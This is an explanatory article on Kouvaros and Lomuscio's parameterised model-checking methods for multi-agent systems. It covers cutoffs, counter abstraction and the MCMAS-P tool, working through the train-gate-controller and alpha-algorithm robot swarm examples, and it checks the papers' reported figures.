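# Verifying robot swarms and multi-agent systems of any size: the work of Kouvaros and Lomuscio at Imperial College London

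## The problem of checking a system whose size is unknown

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that share an environment and each act on their own information, such as robots in a search party, trains on a line, or bidders in an auction. Verifying such a system means trying to prove mathematically that it does what its designers want. Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, computer scientists at Imperial College London, have worked since 2013 on a hard version of this problem, in which all the agents are copies of one design and their number isn't known in advance.

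A proof that ten robots never block each other does not cover eleven, because the extra robot may crowd the others out of a passage. Checking eleven robots, then twelve, then thirteen would never end. In his doctoral thesis, *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros (2015) uses the name "unbounded multi-agent systems" for systems in which the number of agents is finite in every deployment but unknown to the designer. His examples include robot swarms, voting protocols, auctions and industrial supply chains.

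### Model checking and the growth of the state space

All this work uses model checking, which automatically and exhaustively checks whether a mathematical model of a system satisfies a property written as a logical formula. The model is a graph of every state the system can be in and every step between states. An early procedure by Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, runs in time proportional to the size of the formula and to the size of the graph, so it is fast when the graph is small. But each added agent multiplies the number of states, an effect known as state explosion. If one agent has three possible states, ten agents have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states, and thirty agents have about 200 trillion.

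Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how the model and the checking time grow with the number of robots. Their robots move along tracks with unreliable position sensors and must halt inside a goal region. With two robots the model had 201 states. With thirty it had about 1.26 × 10²⁷, which the checker still handled in 18 seconds because it stores sets of states in compressed form. Sixty robots took 868 seconds. At ninety, the checker had not finished building the model after an hour. A faster machine could check larger swarms, but checking a finite list of sizes does not by itself tell the designer whether the system works at sizes beyond those checked.

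### One template, any number of copies

Kouvaros and Lomuscio start from an agent template, which describes a single agent. It lists the agent's local states (each is everything the agent has access to at a given moment), its actions, a protocol that fixes which actions it may take in each local state, and a rule that determines its next local state. A similar description defines the environment, a single component that all the agents interact with, such as a traffic controller or a robot arena. For any number n, the concrete system S(n) consists of n numbered copies of the template and one environment. A global state of S(n) is a list (l₁, …, lₙ, l_E) of the local states of agents 1 to n and of the environment. These two finite descriptions define the infinite family S(1), S(2), S(3), …. If agents have different roles, each role has its own template, and n becomes a list of the number of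 agents in each role.

The designer chooses between two kinds of model, which differ in how the copies act together. In a synchronous system, every agent acts at each tick of a global clock. An agent's next local state depends on its own action, the environment's action, and the *set* of actions that the agents perform at that tick. A set records which actions occurred but not which agents, or how many, performed them, so the same rule works for any number of agents.

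In an interleaved system, only one action happens at a time, and components coordinate through shared actions. Components that share an action must all perform it together, and if the protocol of any one of them forbids it at that moment, none of them can. An action may belong to one agent alone, to one agent and the environment, or to all components. In the example of robots on tracks, each robot moves forward by its own action, and a shared action, possible only when every robot has had its turn, starts the next round. Without that shared action, one robot could run to the end of its track while the others stood still. Interleaving allows this, but it is not the scenario Kouvaros and Lomuscio wanted to model.

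### Properties about time and knowledge

Designers state what they want from the system in temporal-epistemic logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time and what each agent knows. A standard example concerns trains that share a tunnel with room for only one of them:

AG(tunnel₁ → K₁ ¬tunnel₂)

The letter A stands for "on every possible path", G for "at every moment", K₁ for "agent 1 knows that", and ¬ for "not". The formula means that on every possible path, at every moment, if train 1 is in the tunnel, then train 1 knows that train 2 is not.

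Agent 1 "knows" a fact in a global state if the fact holds in every reachable global state in which agent 1 has the same local state. In the train formula, the knowledge operator adds nothing. Whether train 1 is in the tunnel is part of its local state, so if the two trains are never in the tunnel together, then whenever train 1 is in the tunnel, train 2 is outside in every reachable state that looks the same to train 1. The formula is therefore equivalent to plain mutual exclusion. The operator matters when the fact lies outside the agent's own state. For example, one requirement for foraging robots in Kouvaros's thesis is that whenever some robot has found a food source, every robot knows it.

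The train formula names trains 1 and 2, but the designer wants the property to hold for all trains. The indexed formula AG(tunnelᵢ → Kᵢ ¬tunnelⱼ) replaces the numbers with variables and requires the result for every choice of distinct agents i and j. The same formula applies to any system with at least two trains. It is shorthand for two ordinary formulas in S(2) and for 870 in S(30).

Checking one of the 870 is enough, because all copies follow the same template and start under the same conditions. For any possible run of the system, there is therefore another in which two agents have swapped roles throughout. If trains 7 and 19 could violate the property, so could trains 1 and 2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio adapt this argument, known as symmetry reduction, from earlier work by Emerson and Sistla. The formula no longer grows with the number of agents, but the number of states still does, and there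 are still infinitely many sizes to check.

The logic is restricted in two ways. Its formulas can express what holds on all paths but not what holds on some path, for a reason explained later with simulation. In the interleaved setting, it also omits the operator X, "at the next step". Kouvaros explains why with a ring of processes that pass a token in one direction. The formula AG(token₁ → XXXXX token₁) states that whenever process 1 has the token, it has it again exactly five steps later, which is true only in a ring of five. A formula with X can therefore count the agents, and Emerson and Kahlon showed in 2003 that this can make it impossible for any algorithm to decide whether a property holds for all sizes. Kouvaros keeps X for synchronous systems, because all agents move at each tick and adding more does not lengthen the run.

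### What no algorithm can do, and what some can

The parameterised model checking problem is to determine whether an indexed formula about m distinct agents holds in S(n) for every n ≥ m, given an agent template and an environment.

Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm returns the right answer for every input. Each S(n) is finite, so a user who checks the sizes in turn will find a failure if there is one, given enough time and memory. But this method can never rule out a failure at a larger size.

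Some researchers restrict the systems or the formulas until an algorithm exists that is both sound (it gives only correct answers) and complete (it always gives an answer). Others allow a wider range of systems and settle for a procedure that is sound but sometimes gives no answer. Kouvaros and Lomuscio have done both, nearly always using a cutoff, which is a number c such that the formula holds in S(c) exactly when it holds in every S(n) with n ≥ c. Once c is known, only S(c) and any smaller systems need to be checked, instead of infinitely many.

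To prove that c is a cutoff, one has to compare systems of different sizes, using simulation. One model simulates another if it can reproduce every behaviour of the other. More exactly, there must be a way of pairing their states so that the initial states form a pair, paired states agree on all the basic facts that appear in the formula, and every path from a state in the second model has a matching path from its partner in the first. States that an agent cannot tell apart must also have matching partners. If a property holds on every path of the simulating model, it therefore holds on every path of the simulated one. The formulas are restricted to claims about all paths because a claim that some good path exists could be true in the simulating model and false in the simulated one.

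The first of the 2013 papers has a short proof that illustrates the method. Suppose that every action is either private to one agent or common to all, and that the formula names k agents. Any run of a system with n > k agents becomes a legal run of S(k) when agents k + 1 to n are deleted, because their private actions affected nobody else and the remaining agents can still perform the common ones. Conversely, a run of S(k) can be extended to n agents by having each added agent imitate agent 1, repeating every private action of agent 1 straight after it. The added agents are then in the same local state as agent 1 whenever a common action comes up, so they can join in. The repeated actions make the run longer but change nothing about agents 1 to k, and such idle steps don't affect the truth value of a formula without "next". Each system therefore simulates the other, and k is a cutoff.

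Checking a formula about two robots therefore requires only a system of two robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used this to prove, in under a tenth of a second, that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region, however many robots there are. They also disproved a stronger property, that a halted robot knows that the others have halted too. The sensors may give different readings, so another robot may still be moving.

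Some systems have no such cutoff. In *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio constructed a small template for which no single number serves as a cutoff for all formulas about two agents. Each time an agent goes round a certain loop, a different agent must first have moved into another state, so the number of laps an agent can make depends on how many other agents there are. For any proposed cutoff c, a formula that counts laps holds with c agents and fails with c + 1. In *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, a later survey of his work, Kouvaros argues that systems without cutoffs are often impractical ones with loops of this kind, and that experience suggests real systems tend to have cutoffs. That is a reason to look for a cutoff, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular system has one, so a user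 still needs a procedure that establishes one.

### From network protocols to agents

Before 2013, Emerson and Namjoshi had used cutoffs for processes arranged in a ring (1995), and Emerson and Kahlon had used them for processes whose moves depend on which states the others are in (2000). Much of the literature on cutoffs deals with networks of a fixed shape, such as a ring, a tree or a line. The Imperial work instead sets conditions on how agents synchronise with each other and with their environment, which suits robots and trains better because they aren't connected in a fixed network.

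The other novelty is that the properties being checked can refer to what agents know. Kouvaros wrote in his thesis that he knew of no earlier parameterised verification for multi-agent systems, and that the protocol researchers had dealt only with temporal properties. He argued that their cutoff techniques do not carry over easily because the knowledge operator requires stronger notions of simulation. This claim is fair for the logic as a whole, though some of his own test properties, including the train formula, could do without the operator. He also proved that, for his interleaved systems, any pairing of states that matches the basic facts and the paths also matches the agents' knowledge. The conditions on synchronisation seem more consequential than the addition of knowledge because they determine which systems a method can handle.

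The first paper of 2013 had a complete method, but every shared action moved all the agents at once, so a controller could not admit one train to a tunnel and keep another out. The second paper, published the same year, removed that limit. Two papers on robot swarms followed in 2015, and in October of that year Kouvaros submitted his thesis, with Lomuscio as his adviser. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016), a long article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, extended the approach to agents with different roles. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio later wrote with Edoardo Pirovano and Hashan Punchihewa, dealt with systems whose agents join and leave while the system is running, which a proof for every fixed size does not cover. By 2023, when Kouvaros published his survey, the group had also applied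 its methods to security protocols, the spread of opinions in swarms, and the proportion of faulty agents a system can tolerate.

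## Trains sharing a tunnel: two agents that stand for any number

The train-gate-controller is a common benchmark in verification. Each train runs on its own circular track, all the tracks pass through a shared tunnel, and a controller operates the lights. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used this benchmark in the second of their 2013 papers.

The train template has three states: waiting (W), in the tunnel (T) and away (A). A train goes from W to T by the action *enter*, from T to A by *exit*, and from A back to W by *approach*. The controller is either green (G) or red (R). It turns red on *enter* and green on *exit*. Each *enter* or *exit* involves the controller and exactly one train, while *approach* is private to a train. At the start, all trains are waiting and the controller is green. The property to check is the train formula introduced earlier, AG(tunnelᵢ → Kᵢ ¬tunnelⱼ).

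When the light is green, the tunnel is empty and each of the n trains is waiting or away, which gives 2ⁿ reachable states. When it is red, one of the n trains is in the tunnel and each of the others is waiting or away, which gives another n·2ⁿ⁻¹. The total, 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹, is 8 for two trains and about 1.15 × 10⁷ for twenty. The paper gives 1.15 × 10²⁷ for twenty trains, evidently a misprint, since its figures for forty and sixty trains (2.30 × 10¹³ and 3.57 × 10¹⁹) agree with the formula.

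The group's ordinary model checker, MCMAS, took 3 seconds to check the property for twenty trains, 128 seconds for forty and 1,317 seconds for sixty. It had not finished after an hour for eighty. MCMAS-P, the version for unbounded systems, checked two trains and proved the property for any number of them in under 0.1 seconds.

### Why two trains are enough

The proof depends on a condition that Kouvaros and Lomuscio call a shared simulation, which involves only one train and the controller. It pairs train states with controller states, and the two initial states must form a pair. If a train state and a controller state form a pair, and the train can reach a shared action from its state through zero or more private moves, then the controller must permit that action in its present state, and the two states that result from the action must also form a pair.

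For the trains, the pairs are W with G, T with R, and A with G. A waiting train can enter, and green permits it. A train in the tunnel can exit, and red permits it. A train that is away can approach and then enter, and green permits that too. These pairs are also the three reachable states of the system with one train, so MCMAS-P runs the test by building S(1) and checking that the controller permits each shared action whenever the train is ready for it.

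Kouvaros and Lomuscio also assume that the controller permits each shared action in exactly one of its states. Together with the simulation, this implies that the controller always returns to its initial state before it serves a different train. Suppose that train 1 has been through the tunnel and that train 2, which has not moved since the start, can now enter. The initial states form a pair, so the controller permitted *enter* at the start. It permits *enter* in only one state, so it must now be back in its initial state. An induction extends the argument to trains that have already used the tunnel.

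Two trains can reproduce anything that happens to trains 1 and 2 in a larger system. Erasing trains 3 to n from a run with n trains, and putting an idle step wherever one of them moved, leaves a legal run of S(2). The erased trains may have changed the light, but by the time train 1 or train 2 next uses the tunnel, the controller is back in the state those two trains left it in. While train 3 is in the tunnel, the light is red in the large system and green in the small one, but this doesn't affect whether the formula holds, because the formula mentions only trains.

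In the other direction, a run with n trains becomes a run with n + 1 if the extra train waits for ever. If some actions are common to all agents, an idle agent could block the rest, so the extra agent instead copies agent 1's moves before each common action, much as in the first paper's proof. The controller permits this for the same reason as before.

A violation would therefore appear with a hundred trains if and only if it appears with two. For formulas about m agents, the cutoff is max(2, m). Kouvaros later reduced it to max(1, m) in his thesis, so a formula about one agent can be checked with only one agent.

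The condition is quite restrictive because it in effect requires a controller that lends a resource to one agent at a time. A tunnel with room for two trains fails it. The controller would have to track whether 0, 1 or 2 trains are inside. Since it may permit each action in only one state, entering an empty tunnel and entering one with a train inside have to be separate actions. A waiting train is ready for either, but when the tunnel is empty the controller permits only one of them. The two-train tunnel may still have a cutoff, but this method cannot supply it.

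The small template without a cutoff, from the same 2013 paper, fails the test for a deeper reason. Each agent starts in a state s. Action a takes it to a dead end, t, and action b takes it to a state u, from which it can return to s by a private move. The controller makes a and b alternate, starting with a. Each visit to u therefore requires another agent to take action a first and get stuck in t.

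With three agents, agent 1 can visit u twice, and by then both others are in the dead end. So if one of three agents visits u twice, no other agent ever reaches u. This is false with four agents, because agent 1 can visit u twice, leaving two others in the dead end, and then take action a itself, after which the fourth agent goes to u. The same argument with c − 1 visits instead of two rules out any other cutoff c.

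### Three classes of system with a quick method

The 2013 method allowed only one kind of agent. In his thesis, Kouvaros let agents have different roles and sorted systems by the kinds of action they use. Besides the kinds already described, the environment may now share an action with all agents of one role, or with two agents of different roles. No quick method handles every kind of action at once, but Kouvaros found a quick method for each of three combinations, which he labels SFE, SGS and SMR. In the table, mᵢ is the number of agents of role i that the formula refers to, and dᵢ is the number of "guard" states (described in the SMR example below) in the template for that role.

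| Class | Who takes part in shared actions, with the environment | Simulation test | Cutoff for role i | Systems to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFE | all agents of a role, or all agents | no | max(1, mᵢ) | one |
| SGS | one agent, or all agents | yes | max(1, mᵢ) | one |
| SMR | one agent, or two agents of different roles | yes | max(1, mᵢ + dᵢ) | every size from m to the cutoff |

SFE is the only class with a complete procedure, but the trade-off is that the environment can never single out an agent. The halting robots of the first 2013 paper belong to this class. In his thesis, Kouvaros adds a second kind of robot, which has no sensor and halts on a signal from the first kind. The property to prove is that a halted robot of either kind knows it is in the goal region. Its formula refers to one robot of each kind, and checking a system with one of each is enough to prove the property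 for any number of robots.

The trains belong to SGS. Kouvaros's version has priority trains and normal trains, and the controller has a separate green for each. It can switch to the green for normal trains only when the tunnel is empty and every priority train is away. The switch is an action common to all trains. Between switches, the earlier argument applies unchanged because the controller returns to the same green before it serves another train. The formula now names two trains of each kind, so the cutoff is two of each. The method for SGS is inconclusive when the simulation test fails. Kouvaros lists the protocols that keep processors' memory caches consistent among the systems that are hard to fit to SGS.

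SMR allows agents of different roles to interact in pairs, but one of the two serves only as a guard. Its state determines whether the action is possible, and the action does not change that state. In Kouvaros's example, robots leave a nest to search for food. A robot is resting, wandering, moving towards food or scanning an area, and a food source is either found or not found. A wandering robot can spot a source only if no robot has found it yet, so the source's state guards that action. A source becomes "found" only if some robot is moving towards it, so the robot's state guards that action.

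The guards make the cutoff larger. In a big system, robot 1 may interact with source 57, which does not exist in the small one. The small system therefore needs one spare agent for each guard state, to stand in for the missing partner. Robots have one guard state and food sources have two, so for a formula about one robot and one source, the cutoff is 1 + 1 = 2 robots and 1 + 2 = 3 sources. Since this is more agents than the formula refers to, the smaller combinations need checking as well, for a total of six systems.

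Kouvaros reports that the property "whenever a source is found, every robot knows it" is true for any number of robots and sources, with 648 reachable states in the largest system and a checking time that rounds to zero. Neither the state count nor the verdict matches the templates he draws. Two robots with four states each and three sources with two states each have at most 4² · 2³ = 128 combinations. The drawn robot also has no memory of what has been found. It is in the state "moving towards food" both just before and just after the source becomes "found", so by the definition of knowledge it cannot know whether the source has been found, and the property should fail with one robot and one source. The model he ran probably had more states than the drawing. The cutoff calculation is sound for the drawn templates, but the verdict is hard to confirm from them.

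### From an input file to a verdict

A user of MCMAS-P writes a file with the templates, the environment, the type of each action, and the formulas. If the action types fit SFE, the tool computes the cutoff at once. If they fit SGS or SMR, it first runs the simulation test on each template together with the environment, which takes time polynomial in their size. If the test fails or the system belongs to none of the three classes, the tool uses a general procedure that is much slower and may never stop.

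Once it has a cutoff, MCMAS-P builds the smallest system to which the formula applies, replaces the indexed formula with a single instance about agents 1 to m, and passes both to MCMAS. It repeats this for each size up to the cutoff. If every check succeeds, the property holds for any number of agents. If one fails, the tool returns "false", meaning the property fails for at least one size. A failure at the cutoff also occurs in all larger systems, but a failure below it may occur only in small ones.

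### Trains that vanish and variables without limits

All these results assume that the number of agents, though unknown, stays fixed during a run. Kouvaros pointed out in his thesis that if a train drops out of the system while in the tunnel, the controller never turns green again.

In 2019 Kouvaros and colleagues reduced such open systems to the earlier problem. They added actions for joining and leaving to the agent template, along with two states, one for an agent that has not joined yet and one for an agent that has left for good. A run in which agents come and go then corresponds to a run with a fixed number of agents, some of them not yet active or already gone. The correspondence is exact if only finitely many agents join in a run, which is a reasonable assumption for physical machines.

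The reduction gives a complete procedure for the synchronous systems described earlier, but it does not make the problem decidable in general. In interleaved systems such as the trains, adding the joining and leaving states can destroy a cutoff. Kouvaros and colleagues prove that the cutoff still holds if a newcomer can at first only take part in the next action common to all agents, and that action brings it to the same state as an agent already present.

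Their tool, MCMAS-OP, checked an open version of the trains example with 45 reachable states. It confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, and it refuted the claim that a red light always turns green eventually. Kouvaros and colleagues attribute the refutation to trains that leave the system while inside the tunnel. But in the version they write out in full, a train can also wait in the tunnel forever, so the claim would fail for a fixed set of trains too. Synchronous systems took more computation to check. A model of robots on a track with a goal region at positions 2 and 3 had 1.49 million states and took 30 seconds to build.

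The method also assumes that each agent has finitely many states, which excludes variables such as an unbounded counter. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2017) removed this assumption in *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* by combining their approach with predicate abstraction, which replaces a variable's exact value with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it exceeds a limit. A finite template can then stand for an infinite one. They tried this on a version of the trains whose variables can take infinitely many values. The group has also worked on security protocols, agents that read and write structured data, and, in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Parameterised model checking for alternating-time temporal logic*, properties about what agents can bring about by choosing a strategy.

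### Searching backwards without a cutoff

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, use no cutoffs. Their tool, SAFE, starts from a description of the bad states, such as "there are two different trains in the tunnel". This formula does not limit how many other trains exist, so it covers systems of every size. A model checker then computes a formula for all states from which a bad state is one step away, then two steps, and so on. The system is unsafe if the growing set of states comes to include an initial state, and safe if a further step adds no new states before that happens. The model checker tests both conditions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula about data such as arrays can be true.

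For interleaved systems, every answer from this search is correct, and the search finds every unsafe system, but it may run for ever on a safe one. Felli and colleagues prove that it stops if the conditions on actions and the description of the bad states never compare one agent's variables with another's, though they may compare a variable with a constant. For systems in which every agent that can act must do so, a "safe" verdict is still reliable, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

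SAFE proved the version with priority and normal trains safe in 6.7 seconds on a 2015 laptop. MCMAS-P checked the same scenario in a time that rounds to zero, though on a faster machine. Since the knowledge operator adds nothing to the train formula, both tools established essentially the same fact. SAFE slows down quickly as the number of templates grows. In another example, an unknown number of robots attack a position defended by a robot cannon, and snow may block any of the paths. With one kind of attacker, SAFE found in 2.7 seconds that some robot can get through. With four kinds, it took 1,530 seconds.

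Felli and colleagues consider the main advantage of their approach to be that it handles systems for which the cutoff methods give no answer. They somewhat overstate what those methods require, because the simulation test for SGS and SMR needs only a template and the environment, not an abstract model of the whole system as they write. But the advantage is real, since the tunnel with room for two trains fails the simulation test but is an ordinary problem for SAFE. The bad states are those with three different trains inside, and the search is certain to stop because all the conditions compare a train or the controller with constants. The snow is another example, since SAFE can leave such background facts open and cover every possibility in one run.

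SAFE can only determine whether the system can reach a bad state. It cannot express what an agent knows when that knowledge depends on more than the present state, or that something must eventually happen. For example, it cannot express that a red light always turns green again, because no single state violates that claim.

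## The alpha algorithm: robots that fail to stay connected

The purpose of the alpha algorithm is to keep a swarm of wireless robots together, so its designers need a guarantee about what keeps happening, which SAFE cannot express. Each robot can tell only how many others are within radio range. It counts as connected if it has at least α neighbours, where α is a threshold that the designer sets. It is always in one of two modes, "forward" or "coherence", and it follows four rules:

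- In forward mode and connected, it moves ahead.
- In forward mode and not connected, it turns through 180° and switches to coherence mode.
- In coherence mode and not connected, it moves ahead.
- In coherence mode and connected, it makes a random 90° turn and switches to forward mode.

A robot that loses the swarm therefore turns back and keeps going until it finds enough neighbours.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) tested whether each robot knows that it will be connected infinitely often. This is written Kᵢ GF conᵢ, where F means "at some later moment", so GF means "again and again, without end". As with the trains, the knowledge operator adds nothing, because any run that robot i considers possible at the start is the tail of a run from the initial state, and cutting off the beginning of a run does not change what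 happens infinitely often in it.

The property is also weaker than a designer wants. Dixon points out in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that a swarm could satisfy it after splitting into several groups, as long as every robot had enough neighbours in its own group.

### Robots on a 5 × 5 grid

Kouvaros and Lomuscio model robots on a 5 × 5 grid that wraps round, so a robot that leaves on the right reappears on the left. The radio range is one square. All robots start in the same square and each picks one of four directions. In every round after that, each robot moves one square, reports its position to the environment, which tells it whether it is connected, and then applies the rules. The environment keeps a counter for each square, which stops at α + 1 because higher counts make no difference. This limit keeps the environment finite however many robots there are. An action shared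 by all robots ends each phase of a round, so the robots in effect move in step.

Dixon and her colleagues had earlier checked the algorithm for small, fixed numbers of robots. They first let the robots move at their own pace or take turns, but the property failed for every grid and every number of robots they tried, because the first robot to move could lose contact for good. They concluded that moving in step was the best approximation, despite the small physical differences between real robots.

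Kouvaros and Lomuscio used the slower general procedure for the alpha algorithm. The quick method for the trains needs a controller that returns to the same state between agents, but here the environment has to collect reports from many robots in a row.

### One abstract agent for all the others

The procedure begins with counter abstraction. For a formula about m agents, it keeps agents 1 to m and the environment as they are and replaces all the other agents with a single abstract agent. The abstract agent's state is the set of template states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies. The set does not record how many agents occupy each state.

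The train example shows how the abstract agent moves. Suppose all the unnamed trains are waiting, so the set is {W}, and one of them enters the tunnel. If it was the only one waiting, the set becomes {T}. This is a "shrink" move, because the state the train leaves drops out of the set. If other trains are still waiting, the set becomes {W, T}, which is a "grow" move. The abstract model allows both moves because it does not record the number of trains. An action common to all agents is possible only if every state in the set permits it, and it then replaces each one with its successor.

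Every run of a system with more than m agents has a matching run in the abstract model. The named agents behave the same way in both. An unnamed agent that is alone in its state makes a shrink move, and one that shares its state makes a grow move. So if a formula about all paths holds in the abstract model, it holds in every system with more than m agents. The system with exactly m agents can be checked directly.

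In his thesis, Kouvaros used this method to verify MSI, MESI and MOESI, three of the cache protocols that are hard to fit to the quick methods. The property he checked was that whenever one processor's copy of the data is modified, that processor knows that another processor's copy is invalid. All three protocols satisfied it. Their abstract models had 108, 173 and 216 states, and the checks took 1, 2 and 6 seconds.

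If the abstract model violates the formula, the violation may be a false alarm, so it doesn't prove that any real system violates the formula. In the train example, an unnamed train enters the tunnel and then leaves by a grow move, as though a second unnamed train were still inside. The light turns green and train 1 enters. Then the imaginary second train leaves, the light turns green again, and train 2 joins train 1 in the tunnel, a collision that no real system allows.

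### Searching for a cutoff

When the abstract model violates the formula, the procedure looks for a cutoff by comparing the model with concrete systems of increasing size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call this comparison a gs-simulation, where "gs" stands for "global-synchronous", their name for actions common to all components.

To pass, a concrete system S(c) must reproduce everything the named agents can do in the abstract model. Whenever a named agent can act in the abstract model, perhaps after some moves by unnamed agents, the spare agents in S(c) must be able to move so that the named agent can take the same action there. Since the abstract model reproduces every larger system, an S(c) that passes does too. So if the formula holds in S(c), it holds in all larger systems.

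A failure in S(c) must also persist when more agents join, but an extra agent stuck in the wrong state could block a common action. The test therefore tracks one template state in which any number of extra agents can wait. Before each common action, an agent in that state must be able to reach a state that permits the action, using only its private moves and its moves with the environment, and must return the environment to its original state. If one extra agent can do this, any number can, one after another. The limit on the counters helps in the alpha model because once a square's counter reaches its maximum, more robots can report from that square without changing the counter.

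If S(c) passes, c is a cutoff, and the remaining step is to check every system from S(m) to S(c). The search may never end, because some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros states in his thesis that a system with three priority trains and three normal trains passes the test. But it cannot pass with grow moves as described above, because it would have to reproduce the imaginary collision. The quick method still gives an answer for the trains.

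### Why the property holds for two robots and fails for three

The abstract model of the alpha algorithm with one named robot violated the property, which triggered the search for a cutoff. The search found a cutoff of 3. In the thesis, it took 507 of the 532 seconds needed for the whole verification. The property failed for one robot, held for two and failed for three. By the definition of a cutoff, it also fails for every larger number.

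The system with three robots had 177,243 states and took 15 seconds to check. Direct checking took 197 seconds for five robots and ran out of time for seven. The paper gives 2.76 × 10³⁴ states for five robots, which must be a misprint. A robot has at most 4,000 local states (25 squares × 5 direction values × 2 modes × 2 connection values × 8 phases), so five robots have at most about 10¹⁸ combinations. The environment's counters add no further states, because each combination determines their values.

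All three verdicts can be confirmed by hand. A single robot never has a neighbour. Two robots are always either both connected or both not, so when they lose contact, both turn round and retrace their last step, which brings them back into range. (This assumes that they keep moving. The formal model also lets all components idle for ever, and a pair that idled out of range would stay out of range.)

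Suppose there are three robots, and two go east while one goes west. After one step the lone robot has no neighbours, so it turns round and heads east in coherence mode. The other two are in the same square and still connected, so they keep going east. All three now move in the same direction at the same speed, so the lone robot never catches up.

| Steps taken | Column of the pair | Column of the lone robot | Shortest distance |
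|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Any number of extra robots can travel with the pair, so the same run refutes the property for every swarm of three or more. It also works on any larger grid. The verdict for alpha therefore does not depend on the cutoff, although the procedure reaches it automatically.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio report that they set α to 2, which does not fit these results. Their model counts a robot as connected if at least α + 1 robots, including itself, are in range. With α = 2, two robots could never be connected, so the property would fail for a swarm of two. The results fit α = 1, or a version in which a robot counts itself as a neighbour. Kouvaros repeats the mismatch in his thesis. The conclusion changes little, because with α = 2 the counterexample works with three robots going east and one going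 west, so the property still fails for every swarm of four or more.

### From the grid to real robots

A 5 × 5 grid is a crude model of a robot arena. The model also leaves out collision avoidance, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their method cannot handle because the method needs a finite environment. If each square could hold only one robot, the grid would be full at 25, so a proof for any number of robots has to let them share squares. Dixon's models allowed only one robot per square, but they could cover only small swarms.

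Dixon lists other differences. The algorithm's designers intended a robot's step to be shorter than the distance at which it avoids others, and that distance to be shorter than the radio range, but her team at first set all three to one square. The models also ignore uncertainty, such as unreliable reception at the edge of the radio range. The lone robot in the counterexample stays two squares behind only because all the robots have exactly the same speed and heading, and with real robots the gap would drift.

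Dixon reports that her team's failing runs seem to match a documented flaw in the algorithm, which appears when only one link joins a robot or a group to the rest of the swarm. The run with three robots fails for a similar reason, since the pair does not wait for the third robot as long as each of them has a neighbour. A positive result would have been much weaker evidence than these failures, because a proof for a 5 × 5 grid does not even cover a 6 × 6 grid. Dixon sees model checking as an aid to designing swarms, not a replacement for simulations and experiments. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarm systems.

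### How many faulty robots a swarm can tolerate

In 2017, Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a way to test whether a swarm of any size tolerates a given proportion of faulty agents. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* describes the method and uses the alpha algorithm as its case study. They construct a second template, for faulty agents, from the ordinary one. A faulty agent can do everything a correct one can, but one of its variables may also take a wrong value at any step. A yes-or-no variable may flip, take a random value or get stuck. A number may wrongly go up or down by one, and a variable such as direction may change to the wrong value or fail to change. For example, an alpha robot might wrongly register that it has no neighbours, or fail to turn round.

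The question is whether a property φ holds in every system of n agents where at most n/λ, rounded down, are faulty. With λ = 5, this allows one faulty robot in a swarm of five to nine and two in a swarm of ten to fourteen. The designer can require that φ always holds despite the faults, or only that the swarm recovers, so that φ eventually holds after a fault.

Finding the threshold with this method means trying one ratio after another, which is slow and often impractical. In 2018, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how to compute it in a single run. They take a system of n agents, any of which may fail, and work backwards from violations of the property. For a property that forbids certain bad states, they label each bad state with the proportion of agents that have shown a fault by then. They give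 each earlier state the smallest label among the states it can lead to, and repeat this until no label changes. The label of the initial state is the smallest proportion of faulty agents that can break the property. If it is 3/10 in a swarm of ten, the swarm tolerates two faulty robots but not three. They use cutoffs to extend the calculation to swarms of any size, and tried it on protocols for transport and aggregation.

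Such a threshold is useful only if the swarm works when no robot is faulty. In the 2015 model, swarms of three or more robots violate the connectedness property even when none is faulty, so no proportion of faults is tolerable for that property.

### Swarms that act at random

The 2015 verdict also doesn't measure how likely the failure is, because the method treats all possible runs alike. If every robot picks its first direction at random, with equal chances, the probability that exactly one of n robots goes the opposite way from all the others is 4n/4ⁿ for n ≥ 3. This is 3/16 for three robots but only about 1 in 26,000 for ten. Other splits may strand robots too, so the total risk may be higher.

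Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended counter abstraction to agents whose moves have probabilities. In their models, a "scheduler" makes the choices that are not random, such as which agent acts next. A typical property is that the probability of some event is at most p whatever the scheduler does.

Each move in the abstract model has the combined probability of all the concrete moves it represents. So for any scheduler in a system with more than m agents, some scheduler in the abstract model gives the event the same probability. The event's highest probability in the abstract model is therefore at least as high as in any of these systems. If it is at most p, the limit p holds for all of them. If it is higher than p, the systems may or may not stay within the limit, as before.

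Lomuscio and Pirovano's example is a swarm that searches for food. A resting robot sets out with probability 0.5, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3 at each time-step. They proved that a swarm of any size has at most a 0.5 chance of bringing two units of food to the nest within six time-steps. This is an upper bound on the swarm's performance, but a designer would usually want a lower bound.

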